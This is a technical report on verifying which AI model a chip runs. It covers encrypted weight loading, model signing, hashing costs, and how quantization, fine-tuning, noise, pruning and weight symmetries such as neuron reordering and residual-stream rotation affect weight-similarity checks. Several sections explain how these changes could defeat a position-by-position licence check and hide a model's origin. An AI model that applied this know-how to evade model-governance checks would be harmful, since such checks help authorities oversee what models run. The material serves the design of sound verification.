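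Ascend-CC could not enforce a licence without an addition. Its authentication code proves that the weights came from someone who holds the key, but an owner can compute a valid code for any model. An authority would have to hold the key itself, or have the firmware hash the decrypted weights and look up the result on a list. The lookup would have to handle changes in number format, because the 910A cannot compute in BF16 and the system converts Llama 3's published weights to FP16 while loading them.

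### Tessera: checking weights as they stream in

On many small devices, the CPU and the AI accelerator share a single memory, which leaves a model exposed. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) used ordinary administrator rights on an Nvidia Jetson board to copy the weights of three small models out of the shared memory, byte for byte.

Tessera is a design for keeping those weights encrypted. A circuit between the memory and the accelerator decrypts them 64 bytes at a time, as the accelerator fetches them. It generates a stream of random-looking bits from a secret key and the memory address, then combines the stream with the encrypted weights. Because the stream does not depend on the weights, the circuit can prepare it while waiting for the memory to respond. Naskar found that generating the stream in software took 4 to 17 nanoseconds on three existing machines, while a memory access took 39 to 72.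 Naskar projects from such measurements that Tessera would keep 98.4% of the memory's maximum speed, but nobody has built the chip.

The encryption hides the weights but does not protect them from tampering. If an attacker flips one encrypted bit, the same bit flips in the decrypted weight, and flipping the first bit of a weight reverses its sign. Naskar calls this the most urgent gap in the design and proposes, as future work, an authentication code for each 64-byte piece and a Merkle tree above the codes, with only the root stored in a secure part of the chip. A mismatch would halt the transfer before the altered weights reached the accelerator.

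Such a tree would check weights every time the chip reads them from memory, while Tinfoil and Ascend-CC check them once, during loading. A 16-byte code for every 64 bytes adds a quarter to the model's size, or 3.4 gigabytes for the example model, and the tree itself would take more space. The root would also depend on the secret key, so the same model would have a different root under each key. To identify models from a public list, the designers would have to build the tree from plain hashes of the decrypted weights.

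### Signed models and attested GPUs

A chip that compares hashes needs a reliable list of them, and model signing can supply part of that list. The publisher hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The main standard, OpenSSF Model Signing, comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Its software reached version 1.0 in April 2025 and version 1.1 that October. In a July episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), the project's lead, Mihai Maruseac, said that version 1.2 was coming soon.

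Sites that distribute models have been the first to adopt signing. Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and the manifests cover settings and tokenizer files as well as weights. Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, has been adding signatures when users upload models. Maruseac also described a possible future in which libraries such as PyTorch would refuse to load a model whose signature fails verification.

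A valid signature shows who published a set of files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the model is safe or approved, and the developer of a forbidden model can sign it too.

Attestation on data-centre GPUs covers only the chip's own configuration, so it doesn't identify the model. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the contents of the company's attestation results, has no entry for the weights. Attesting to the serving program doesn't identify the model either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends that this program be a generic loader, so the same attested program may serve many models.

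Services that do attest to weights add the step in software. Tinfoil does it through the kernel, and *Trusted Model Environment* hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result for every answer. In NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a key server releases the keys to an encrypted model only after checking the CPU and GPU. This protects the model's owner from an untrustworthy machine but gives an outside inspector no hash to compare. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing on the GPU and attesting to the result in hardware, but the attestation depends on Intel's TDX Connect, which they describe as a future capability.

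### How long hashing takes

The time is the model's size divided by the hashing speed. At an assumed 2 gigabytes per second, one terabyte takes 500 seconds on one chip, or about 63 seconds if eight chips each hash an eighth. The division works only with a tree or separate hashes for each part. Published measurements give a wide range of speeds:

| Basis for the speed | GB per second | One terabyte, one processor | Split over eight |
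|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest CPU hash in Gan and Ghodsi | 0.33 | 50 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Dhar and colleagues, larger pieces of data | 1.6 | 625 seconds | 78 seconds |
| Dhar and colleagues, best case | 6.1 | 164 seconds | 20 seconds |
| GPU speed implied by Gan and Ghodsi | about 90 | 11 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

The Ascend-CC figures are for decryption combined with authentication, which is similar work to hashing. The best case applies only to pieces of exactly one kilobyte, so the system processes weights in pieces no larger than that. The GPU figure is an inference from Gan and Ghodsi, who report that hashing GPT2-XL on a CPU took up to 26 seconds and that their GPU version was up to 269 times faster with SHA3. If both numbers describe the same test, the GPU took about a tenth of a second. The speedup for SHA-256 was smaller, up to 52 times on an Nvidia A100, partly because modern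 CPUs have special instructions for it.

Spoczynski and Melara claim that hashing takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That would be more than a terabyte per second, about the full memory bandwidth they quote for a GPU, so a specification shouldn't rely on that speed.

Even the slower accelerator speeds are acceptable for a check at startup. Repeating the check every hour at 1.6 gigabytes per second would take about 2% of the eight chips' time.

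### Near-copies and the number of variants

A hash that fails to match gives the inspector almost no information. About half of its 256 bits differ from the expected value whether the operator changed one bit of one weight, converted the format, reordered the arrays or loaded a completely different model. The inspector therefore can't use the number of differing bits to distinguish small changes in the weights, such as those quantization usually makes, from large ones.

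Hashing each layer separately can sometimes match a fine-tuned model to its original, because some fine-tuning changes only a few layers and leaves the rest identical. Such a match is strong evidence of common origin, but converting the whole model to another format changes the hashes of all its layers.

Under a licence check, every legitimate variant therefore needs its own entry, and a widely used open model could plausibly have thousands. If its developer releases a base version and a chat version, and users run each in ten formats, including BF16, FP8 and several four-bit schemes, that makes 20 sets of weights. If other people have published 1,000 useful fine-tuned versions in three formats each, the total is 3,020. Without a standard array order, eight common memory layouts would raise it to about 24,000 hashes. All of these inputs are assumptions.

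Computing and storing the hashes would take little computing time or storage. Tinfoil packaged and hashed a 183-gigabyte model in just over four minutes. At that rate, one machine could process 3,020 variants in under nine days. A list of 24,000 hashes fits in less than a megabyte.

Deciding which variants to approve would take far more work. For a quantized version, the authority could repeat the conversion and compare hashes, provided the conversion tool gives identical results each time. Maruseac's plans for version 2 of the signing standard include signed statements that one model is a quantized version of another, from which the authority could at least learn which conversion to repeat. Each fine-tuned version would need its own evaluation. If each evaluation took one person a working day, 1,000 of them would occupy four evaluators for a year. Companies also fine-tune models privately,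 and they would have to either show the authority their weights or ask it to approve the hash of a model that no outsider has examined.

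## How quantization, fine-tuning and noise change the weights

Since a hash can't be used to distinguish a small edit from a different model, an inspector who expects alterations needs a similarity measure that falls gradually as the weights change. The simplest is the cosine similarity between two lists, each containing all of one model's weights in the same order. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used this measure to trace language models to their base models and called it parameter cosine similarity (PCS). *AttnDiff* (2026) still uses it as a baseline for newer methods.

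Reading the nine-weight network's table row by row gives the list (0.52, -0.31, 0.45, -0.18, 0.77, -0.62, 0.94, 0.06, 0.28). For a large model, a sample of the reference weights may be enough. A million weights from randomly chosen positions take up two megabytes in BF16, and two unrelated random lists of that length typically score within about 0.001 of zero.

### How far a change moves the cosine

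Let w be the list of original weights and n the list of changes to them. The relative size of the change, e, is the length of n divided by the length of w, with both taken as arrows. If the changes have nothing to do with the weights they alter, the products of matching entries of w and n nearly cancel when added up. The altered list then has a squared length of |w|² + |n|², and the cosine depends only on e:

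cos(w, w + n) ≈ |w|² / (|w| × √(|w|² + |n|²)) = 1/√(1 + e²)

The formula fails when the changes are correlated with the weights. For example, shrinking every weight by a fifth gives e = 0.2 but leaves the cosine at exactly 1.

### Quantization

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few allowed levels. If neighbouring levels are a step s apart, the rounding error u lies between -s/2 and s/2. When the step is small compared with the spread of the weights, every error in that range is about equally likely, so the mean squared error is the average of u² over the range:

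(1/s) × ∫ u² du, from -s/2 to s/2, = s²/12

Weights in a trained network roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero. If an operator stores them in four bits, with 16 levels spread evenly over plus or minus three standard deviations, the 15 gaps between levels are each 0.4 standard deviations wide. The mean squared error is then 0.4²/12, or 0.0133, of the weights' mean square. The relative error e is the square root of that, 0.115, and the cosine between the original and stored weights is 0.993. About 0.3% of the weights lie outside the range and are rounded to the end levels, which barely affects the result.

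| Bits per weight | Levels | Step, in standard deviations | Rounding error e | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.024 | 0.007 | above 0.999 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.4 | 0.115 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.87 |

Rounding the small network's weights to multiples of 0.25 gives (0.5, -0.25, 0.5, -0.25, 0.75, -0.5, 1, 0, 0.25). The cosine with the original is again about 0.993. For the input (1, 0), the output moves only from 0.4972 to 0.50, partly because the errors in neurons 1 and 3 happen to nearly cancel. For the input (0, 1), the output moves from -0.4606 to -0.375, a change of 19%.

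Real formats divide the weights into groups and give each group its own range. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, give the standard formula. For a group whose smallest weight is z and whose largest is M, a b-bit format stores each weight x as a whole number q:

s = (M - z)/(2^b - 1), q = round((x - z)/s)

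One unusually large weight widens the range, and therefore the step, for its whole group. Smaller groups limit this effect, but the file must store more ranges. Malinovskii and colleagues measured the effect on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. The uncompressed model had a perplexity of 5.61. A four-bit method called HQQ raised it to 8.06 at 4.02 bits per weight in total, but only to 5.94 at 4.25 bits, which leaves room for more ranges.

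Some quantization methods, such as GPTQ, don't round every weight to its nearest level. GPTQ runs sample text through the model and adjusts weights during quantization to keep each layer's output close to the original. The resulting weights can be further from the reference copy than plainly rounded ones, so the cosines in the table are only a guide for such files.

### Unpacking a four-bit file

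An inspector can't compare a four-bit file directly with a reference copy, because the file contains codes instead of weights. Suppose all nine weights of the small network form one group. The smallest is -0.62 and the largest 0.94, so the formula above gives a step of 0.104 and the codes 11, 3, 10, 4, 13, 0, 15, 7 and 9. The smallest unit of memory that a chip can address is normally a byte, which has room for two four-bit codes. The software therefore packs 11 and 3 together as 16 × 11 + 3 = 179, and the whole network becomes the five bytes 179, 164, 208, 247 and 144, the last of which is half empty.

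Those five numbers cannot be compared directly with the nine original weights. The inspector first splits each byte into its two codes and converts each code q back to a weight with z + s × q, using its group's z and s. The first weight becomes -0.62 + 0.104 × 11 = 0.524, and the full recovered list has a cosine of 0.999 with the original. Tools differ in how they order the codes and where they store the ranges, so a check needs a separate reader for each format it accepts.

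Some formats transform the weights before quantizing them. HIGGS, which Malinovskii and colleagues propose, applies a random Hadamard transform, which replaces the weights in each group with sums and differences of those weights. A chip can compute with the transformed weights directly, so the original ones may never appear in its memory. The inspector must therefore reverse the transform or apply the same one to the reference copy. Either works because the transform preserves lengths and angles, but both require the operator's random seed.

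### Noise

Independent random noise fits the formula for e exactly. Noise a tenth as large as the weights (e = 0.1) gives a cosine of 1/√1.01, or 0.995. Noise as large as the weights (e = 1) gives 1/√2, or 0.71.

What such noise does to the model follows, for small e, from the linearity theorem of Malinovskii and colleagues. If e_1 to e_L are the relative errors in the model's L weight matrices, then

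new perplexity ≈ old perplexity + α_1e_1² + … + α_Le_L²

Each constant α measures how sensitive the model is to errors in one matrix, whatever caused the errors. The theorem assumes that training has brought the model to a point where small changes in any direction make it slightly worse, so only the squares of the errors matter. Malinovskii and colleagues estimated the constants by adding random noise of 15 different sizes to one matrix at a time, then used them to predict the damage from quantization. The predictions were close to the measured perplexities when quantization kept more than about three bits per weight.

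Quantization results also apply to noise of the same size, because the cause of the error doesn't matter. The best 16-level grid for weights with a bell-shaped distribution has an e of about 0.1. Quantizing Llama 3.1 8B with that grid raised its perplexity from 5.61 to 6.14 and lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, from 65.4% to 61.7%. Noise with e = 0.1 should therefore leave a model somewhat worse but still useful.

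*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only plain weight error. The theorem does not justify methods such as GPTQ, which minimize the error in each layer's output. An inspector therefore can't use the cosine alone to calculate how well a GPTQ-quantized model still works.

The theorem also can't be extended to e = 1, since its predictions already fail below three bits, where e is only about 0.2. Other experiments suggest that noise this large would destroy a model. In one, *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) replaced weights in a 30-layer model with values predicted by a regression. In the gate matrices, the predictions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the weights, so e was about 0.3 or less. Replacing one layer raised perplexity by 16%, but replacing nine or more raised it above 100,000. For comparison, guessing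 evenly among 32,000 tokens gives a perplexity of 32,000. Regression errors are less random than noise and may do more harm at the same size, but e = 1 is more than three times as large.

Some studies report noise in absolute terms, which makes their results harder to use. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) added noise of fixed sizes from 0.0001 to 0.01 to models that write code. The performance of DeepSeek's models held up until the noise reached 0.005, when it dropped sharply for the unquantized versions. If their typical weight were 0.02, noise of 0.005 would give an e of 0.25 and a cosine of 0.97. The noise generally affected quantized versions less.

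*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested fixed noise and noise proportional to each weight on the Pythia models, whose developers published copies from many stages of training. Later copies mostly tolerated less of the proportional noise than earlier ones. The pattern was less clear with fixed noise, probably because the weights change size during training. A specification for recognizing a model "despite noise" should therefore state the noise relative to the weights.

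### Fine-tuning

In full fine-tuning, every weight can move. Training adds a matrix of changes ΔW to each weight matrix W, built up over many small steps. Low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA, restricts the changes to the product of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, then B might be 4,096 by 8 and A might be 8 by 4,096. Training then sets 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This works because fine-tuning often needs few degrees of freedom. Urdshals and colleagues cite an earlier finding that RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights, reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a task when only 200 numbers were adjusted.

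If an operator keeps B and A as a separate adapter, the base weights still have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the reference copy. If the operator adds BA into W instead, nearly every entry of W changes and no separate adapter remains.

Zeng and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B, a Meta base model of about seven billion weights, with ten models derived from it. The table shows six of these models and the e that each cosine implies.

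| Derivative | What its developers did to LLaMA-7B | Cosine | Implied e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Fine-tuned it to follow instructions | 0.9991 | 0.04 |
| Alpaca-LoRA | Did the same with low-rank updates | 0.9987 | 0.05 |
| Vicuna | Fine-tuned it on about 125,000 user conversations | 0.9980 | 0.06 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Connected it to images, using five million image-text pairs | 0.9970 | 0.08 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | Continued its pretraining on Chinese text | 0.9968 | 0.08 |
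| Chinese-Alpaca | Continued its pretraining in Chinese, then fine-tuned it | 0.9952 | 0.10 |

Rounding LLaMA-7B's weights to four bits with evenly spaced levels would change them more than training did in any of the ten derivatives. Yet training taught Chinese-LLaMA much more Chinese, while rounding of a similar size only makes a model slightly worse at what it already does. Training changes the weights in directions that affect behaviour, whereas rounding errors scatter in all directions. A high cosine similarity between two models' weights is therefore good evidence of descent but weak evidence that the models behave alike.

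Four models with separate origins scored between 0.003 and 0.015 against LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-2, which has the same developer and size, scored highest. These scores are low but far above chance, since two random lists of 6.7 billion entries would typically score within about 0.00001 of zero. One likely reason is that some weights, such as the gains in RMSNorm, are mostly positive in every model. An inspector should therefore set the threshold from measurements of unrelated models rather than from the formula for random lists. Even so, noise alone would have to be 66 times as large as the weights to pull a derivative's score down to 0.015.

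Separately trained models differ this much because training starts from random numbers. Zeng and colleagues trained four models, each with 350 million weights, on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. They found similarities of only 0.02 between the models, using a variant of the measure that ignores the order of neurons.

### Training the weights away from their original direction

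If an operator could easily turn the list of weights to point elsewhere while keeping the model useful, a high cosine would be little help against someone hiding a model's origin. Zeng and colleagues tested this by repeating Alpaca's fine-tuning with an extra penalty on similarity to LLaMA-7B. Training had to improve the answers and lower the cosine at the same time. They then measured the average score on eight standard benchmarks:

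| Model | Cosine with LLaMA-7B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, trained normally | 0.999 | 62.5 |
| With the penalty | 0.971 | 40.3 |
| With the penalty | 0.872 | 33.4 |
| With the penalty | 0.802 | 33.2 |
| With the penalty | 0.776 | 33.5 |

Random guessing on these benchmarks would average about 34, so by the time the cosine similarity had fallen to 0.872, the model had lost all the abilities they measure. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model can hardly keep its base model's abilities unless its weights keep a high cosine similarity to the base model's weights.

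That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The damage at 0.971 probably comes more from the penalty than from the distance. Rounding Llama 3.1 8B to 3.25 bits per weight should give a cosine of around 0.98, and the model still scored between 53% and 60% on MMLU in Malinovskii and colleagues' tests. The penalized model scored 23% at 0.971, slightly below chance. The two base models differ, but distance alone can't explain so large a gap. The test also covers only one penalty in one short fine-tuning run, so slower training with much more data might move the weights further and still leave a working model. It also doesn't cover changes that need no training, such as reordering a network's neurons, which can greatly lower the cosine without changing the outputs.

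### Changes that break one-to-one comparison

Inserting a single weight can disrupt a position-by-position comparison. Putting a new weight of 0.1 at the front of the small network's list shifts the nine old weights by one place. Comparing the first nine entries with the original list then gives a score of -0.58, although no old weight has changed. In a long list, such a shift typically brings the score close to zero. Adding a token to a model's vocabulary can have this effect, because it adds a row to the embedding matrix, which usually comes first.

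Misalignment may explain some puzzling results in *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which measured PCS between Llama-2-7B and six models fine-tuned from it.

| Derivative of Llama-2-7B | Training data, in tokens | PCS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.998 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.025 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.013 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.011 |
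| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.010 |

A real change in the weights is unlikely to take PCS from 0.999 to 0.025 in one step, although Zhang and colleagues read the table as showing that PCS stops working after 1.8 billion tokens of fine-tuning. The order-independent measure from *HuRef* still gave 0.999 on WizardMath, so that model's weights had probably barely moved. Chinese-LLaMA-2 has an enlarged vocabulary, but so does the older Chinese-LLaMA, for which Zeng and colleagues obtained 0.997, most likely because they lined up the shared weights first. A specification should therefore require the inspector to match arrays by name and shape, and to leave out added rows, before calculating any score.

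**Long continued training** moves the weights, but how far is less clear. Zeng and colleagues saved copies of a 350-million-weight model during its pretraining and compared copies 50,000 steps apart. The cosine was 0.56 between steps 10,000 and 60,000 and 0.94 between steps 310,000 and 360,000, so the weights were changing more slowly but had not stopped. At that last rate, and if the weights always moved in new directions, the cosine would have fallen to 0.01 after about 78 more stretches of 50,000 steps. This is only a rough guide to larger models, but it gives another reason to suspect that misalignment contributed to the scores for Code Llama and Llemma. The order-independent measure fell to about 0.25 for both, so their weights had probably moved substantially too.

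**Pruning** removes weights to make a model smaller or faster. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero and keeps every array's shape. If the removed weights made up a share f of the sum of the squared weights, the cosine similarity between the pruned and original weights is √(1 - f). In a bell-shaped distribution, the half of the weights closest to zero accounts for only 7% of that sum, so removing them leaves a cosine similarity of 0.96. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.956 to 0.962 on three models pruned this way.

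Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or blocks, which often changes the shapes of the arrays. Sheared-LLaMA, for example, cuts the width of Llama-2-7B from 4,096 to 2,560 or 2,048. Zhang and colleagues report a PCS of exactly 0 for all six versions they tested, probably because the lists could not be compared. An inspector's software should record such cases separately from low scores, because they are not evidence that the models are unrelated. To compare the weights, the inspector would first have to work out which rows and columns were kept.

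**Merging** combines several models into one, most simply by averaging their weights, which requires arrays of the same shape. If two derivatives of one base model have each moved a distance e from it in unrelated directions, their average has moved only e/√2, so it is closer to the base than either parent is. Zhang and colleagues found a PCS of about 0.999 between the merged model EvoLLM-JP and each of its three parents, all of which descend from Mistral 7B. PCS therefore makes the family easy to identify but can't show which members were merged. An equal average of two unrelated models whose weight vectors have similar lengths would score about 0.71 with each.

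Zhang and colleagues also tested what they call distribution merging, in which developers train one model to imitate the outputs of several others. FuseLLM-7B learned from three models this way. Its PCS was 0.9997 with Llama-2-7B, 0.019 with OpenLLaMA and 0 with MPT-7B. Zhang and colleagues count the two low scores as failures to identify a source. The scores are correct if only a model whose weights were inherited counts as a source, because FuseLLM's weights come from Llama-2-7B and it learned only from the outputs of the other two.

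**Added layers** change the numbering of every layer after them. If a developer inserts eight new blocks after block 16 of a 32-block model, the old block 17 becomes block 25. A comparison by block number would match only the first 16 of the original 32 blocks, for a score of about 0.5. The inspector can find the other 16 by comparing each of the 40 blocks with each of the original 32, which takes 1,280 comparisons. The new blocks may not match any original block unless the developer copied them from old ones.

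## How neurons can be reordered without changing the outputs

The order in which a file lists a layer's neurons doesn't affect what the layer computes, a property called permutation symmetry. Transformers have several related symmetries, and each can cause errors in a check that compares weights position by position. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that anyone can defeat its simpler tests by reordering the hidden neurons.

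### Feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer computes a sum with one term for each hidden neuron. If u_j holds the input weights of neuron j, v_j holds its output weights and σ is the non-linear function, then for an input x

output = σ(x·u_1) v_1 + … + σ(x·u_n) v_n

A sum has the same total in any order, so neurons can trade places as long as each keeps its own u and v.

Zeng and colleagues give the same argument in matrix form in their slides on *HuRef*. Let the columns of W_1 hold the input weights and the rows of W_2 the output weights. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying W_1 by P reorders its columns, and multiplying W_2 by the transpose P^T puts its rows in the matching order:

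σ(xW_1P) P^T W_2 = σ(xW_1) P P^T W_2 = σ(xW_1) W_2

The first step holds because σ acts on each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons before or after applying σ gives the same result. The second step holds because P^T undoes P.

Moving the third neuron to the front changes the small network's list of weights to (0.94, 0.06, 0.28, 0.52, -0.31, 0.45, -0.18, 0.77, -0.62). For the input (1, 0), the neurons contribute 0.2632, 0.2340 and 0, so the output is still exactly 0.4972. But the list's cosine similarity with the original falls from 1 to -0.12. Swapping neurons 1 and 3 instead gives a similarity of 0.87, because those two neurons have similar weights. The other three reorderings give similarities between -0.12 and -0.01.

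The n neurons in a layer can be arranged in n! = n × (n - 1) × … × 1 orders. That is six orders for the small network and about 10^39,713 for a layer of 11,008 neurons. Each of the example model's 32 blocks can be reordered independently, so no authority could list the hashes of all the reordered copies. Feed-forward layers hold 64% of that model's weights. If its weights are all of similar size, shuffling only the feed-forward neurons would lower the whole model's cosine similarity with the original to about 0.36.

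In a gated layer, each neuron has a column in the gate matrix, a column in a second input matrix (the "up" matrix) and a row in the output ("down") matrix. All three must move together when the neurons are reordered. A gated neuron can also be rescaled. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) multiplies the neuron's column in the up matrix by a number c and divides its row in the down matrix by c. The number c can be negative, which flips the signs of both, whereas a ReLU neuron allows only positive factors. Rescaling usually changes the cosine less than reordering does. In the small network, for example, doubling the input weights of neuron 1 and halving its output weight leaves the cosine at 0.94.

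### Attention layers

An attention head scores a token with input y against an earlier token with input z by multiplying a query by a key:

score = (yQ)(zK)^T = y QK^T z^T

Only the product QK^T affects the score, so replacing Q with QM and K with K(M^-1)^T leaves the score unchanged for any invertible matrix M, because M and its inverse cancel. The head multiplies a weighted average of the values by O, so replacing V with VM and O with M^-1O also leaves the output unchanged. If the example model has 32 heads with 128 coordinates each, every head allows two such 128-by-128 matrices, one for Q and K and one for V and O.

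*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that reordering a layer's attention heads also leaves its output unchanged, because the layer sums the heads' contributions. Each head's parts of Q, K, V and O must move together. A layer with 32 heads has about 10^35 possible orders.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, restate an earlier proof that these are the only changes that preserve the outputs of a standard attention layer without rotary encoding, except for a negligible set of weights, such as those that make two heads compute identical scores. The proof covers an attention layer on its own. Tran and colleagues know of no complete list of such changes for a whole deep network, so a specification can't be guaranteed to withstand "every change that preserves the outputs".

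Two copies with the same outputs may respond differently to later changes. Kim rescaled the heads of ELECTRA, a text classifier, without changing any prediction. A pruning rule then removed partly different heads from the two copies. The rule ranks heads by the size of their gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's error is to each weight. One pruned copy scored 50.9% and the other 94.8%. A safety evaluation of one copy therefore applies to the other only until someone compresses or retrains them.

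### The residual stream

The entries of the residual stream can also be reordered, but the whole model must use the same order because every block adds its results to the same list. The new order applies to the columns of the matrices that write to the stream (the embedding matrix, O and the down matrix), the rows of every matrix that reads it, and the gains. In the example model, the 4,096 entries have about 10^13,020 possible orders.

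Flipping the sign of an entry also leaves the outputs unchanged, if the weights that write it and the weights that read it all change sign. RMSNorm squares the entries to measure their typical size, so the signs do not affect its scaling. Doubling every entry does not change the outputs either, because RMSNorm divides out the doubling. An operator only has to double the embedding matrix, O and the down matrix, and multiply the constant ε by four.

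Older models often use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries. Reordering leaves that average alone, but flipping signs changes it.

### What rotary encoding restricts

Rotary encoding divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score then contains a rotation between Q and K^T that depends on the distance between the two tokens. M and its inverse cancel only if applying M before any such rotation gives the same result as applying it after.

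With rotary encoding, doubling one coordinate of a query and halving the same coordinate of a key can change their score. For example, the query (1, 0) and the key (0.6, 0.8) score 0.6. At a distance where rotary encoding turns the key by 90 degrees, to (-0.8, 0.6), they score -0.8. If the first coordinate of the query is doubled and that of the key is halved, the score without rotation is still 0.6, but the turned key becomes (-0.8, 0.3) and the score becomes -1.6. Doubling both coordinates of the query and halving both of the key preserves the score at every distance, as does rotating the query and key by the same angle.

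Tran and colleagues proved that the only remaining changes to Q and K that preserve the outputs are rotating and rescaling each pair of dimensions. Different pairs cannot be mixed or swapped.

| Change | Choices without rotary encoding | Choices with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering feed-forward neurons | 10^39,713 per block | The same |
| Matched change to Q and K | Any invertible 128 by 128 matrix per head | One rotation and one scaling for each of 64 pairs |
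| Matched change to V and O | Any invertible 128 by 128 matrix per head | The same |
| Reordering heads | 10^35 per block | The same |
| Reordering the residual stream | 10^13,020 for the whole model | The same |

Many recent models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key and one value. Heads that share a key cannot change independently. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives formulas for how many numbers in Q and K remain free. For a layer with 32 heads of 128 coordinates, the formulas give 524,288 free numbers without rotary encoding or shared keys, and 1,024 with rotary encoding and eight shared keys. V and O keep much more freedom, although *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that heads sharing a value must also share one rotation.

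### AWM's theorems

Because Q and K are so constrained, they are good places to look for evidence of a model's origin. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses them and the embedding matrix to test whether a model was copied. It first works out which changes RMSNorm and rotary encoding allow.

Their theorem on RMSNorm concerns a copy whose embedding matrix E has become

E_new = c E P S

where c is any number except zero, P is a permutation matrix and S is a diagonal matrix of 1s and -1s. RMSNorm passes this change on to the next layer intact if the operator adjusts the gains to match and replaces ε with c²ε.

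The theorem on attention says that Q and K can then change in two ways that preserve the scores. They have to undo the change to the stream, and they may also be multiplied by a matrix T that rotates the coordinate pairs:

Q_new = (1/c) S P^T Q T and K_new = (1/c) S P^T K T

An error term added to each formula represents fine-tuning, pruning and other real alterations. T is a pure rotation, so the theorem doesn't cover the rescaling of individual pairs that Tran and colleagues allow.

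### Rotating the residual stream

A rotation of the whole residual stream is a more serious omission. Here, a rotation is any matrix R with RR^T equal to the identity, so it mixes the entries of the stream but preserves its length. RMSNorm divides by that length, up to a constant, so it divides the rotated stream by the same number as the original. The gains cause the problem because they multiply each entry by a different number after the rotation has mixed them.

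*AWM* concludes in Appendix B.3 that rotations generally fail in this case. RMSNorm passes on a rotation R only if R^T diag(g) R is diagonal, where diag(g) is the diagonal matrix of gains. This is generally true only if R reorders entries and flips signs.

The algebra is correct, but the condition is stricter than it needs to be. It requires RMSNorm to pass on the rotation by itself, while the model's outputs depend only on RMSNorm and the next matrix together. An operator can fold the gains into that matrix, by multiplying each of its rows by the matching gain and setting the gains to 1. After that, nothing stands in the way of a rotation. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that a model with folded gains gives the same outputs for any R if

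- the embedding matrix E becomes ER,
- each matrix W that reads the stream becomes R^T W,
- each matrix W that writes to the stream becomes WR, and
- the final matrix F becomes R^T F.

A small example can check this. The stream is (3, 4), the gains are (1, 2) and a neuron in the next layer has input weights (0.5, 0.1). RMSNorm without gains produces (0.85, 1.13), the gains turn this into (0.85, 2.26), and the neuron's sum is 0.65. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees makes the normalized entries (-0.20, 1.40). If the neuron's weights rotate too but the gains stay where they are, the sum is 1.13 instead of 0.65. Folding the gains into the weights first changes the weights to (0.5, 0.2), which rotate to (0.212, 0.495), and the sum is 0.65 again.

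*AWM* leaves rotations of the residual stream out of its list of permitted changes because Appendix B.3 does not consider folding. This family is very large, since a rotation of 4,096 entries has 8.4 million independent angles. The paper names rotation among the manipulations a good test should withstand, but its theorems cover only the rotation of coordinate pairs in Q and K. None of the six kinds of derivative model in its experiments has a rotated stream.

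Operators with nothing to hide may also run rotated models, because rotation helps with compression. *SliceGPT* rotates the stream so that its most important directions come first, then deletes the least important ones. Deleting 25% of the directions kept 96% of the benchmark performance of Llama-2 70B, or 99% after some fine-tuning. Only the deletion changes the outputs, and the change is slight. Each block gets its own rotation, so the method adds a matrix between blocks to convert from one rotation to the next.

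*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses rotation to make four-bit models more accurate. A few entries of the residual stream are usually far larger than the rest, which makes activations hard to round. Rotating the stream spreads these large values over all the entries. QuaRot folds in the gains, then builds one random rotation for the whole model into the weights before quantizing them. It also makes matched changes to V and O. Rotary encoding prevents it from building the same kind of rotation into Q and K, so the chip rotates queries and keys as it runs. A four-bit Llama-2 70B quantized this way kept 99% of its performance on standard benchmarks.

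*DFRot* (2024) lists further methods of this kind, including SpinQuant and OSTQuant, which learn the rotation instead of drawing it at random. These papers do not show how many operators serve rotated models, but anyone who uses such a tool will load weights whose cosine similarity with the published ones is close to zero. If two operators draw different random rotations, their weights will not match each other either. A licence check that compares weights position by position would reject both operators' weights.

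Models with LayerNorm need one more step because LayerNorm subtracts the average, which singles out one direction in the residual stream (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). The operator first builds this subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

### Why the chip's arithmetic does not reveal the order

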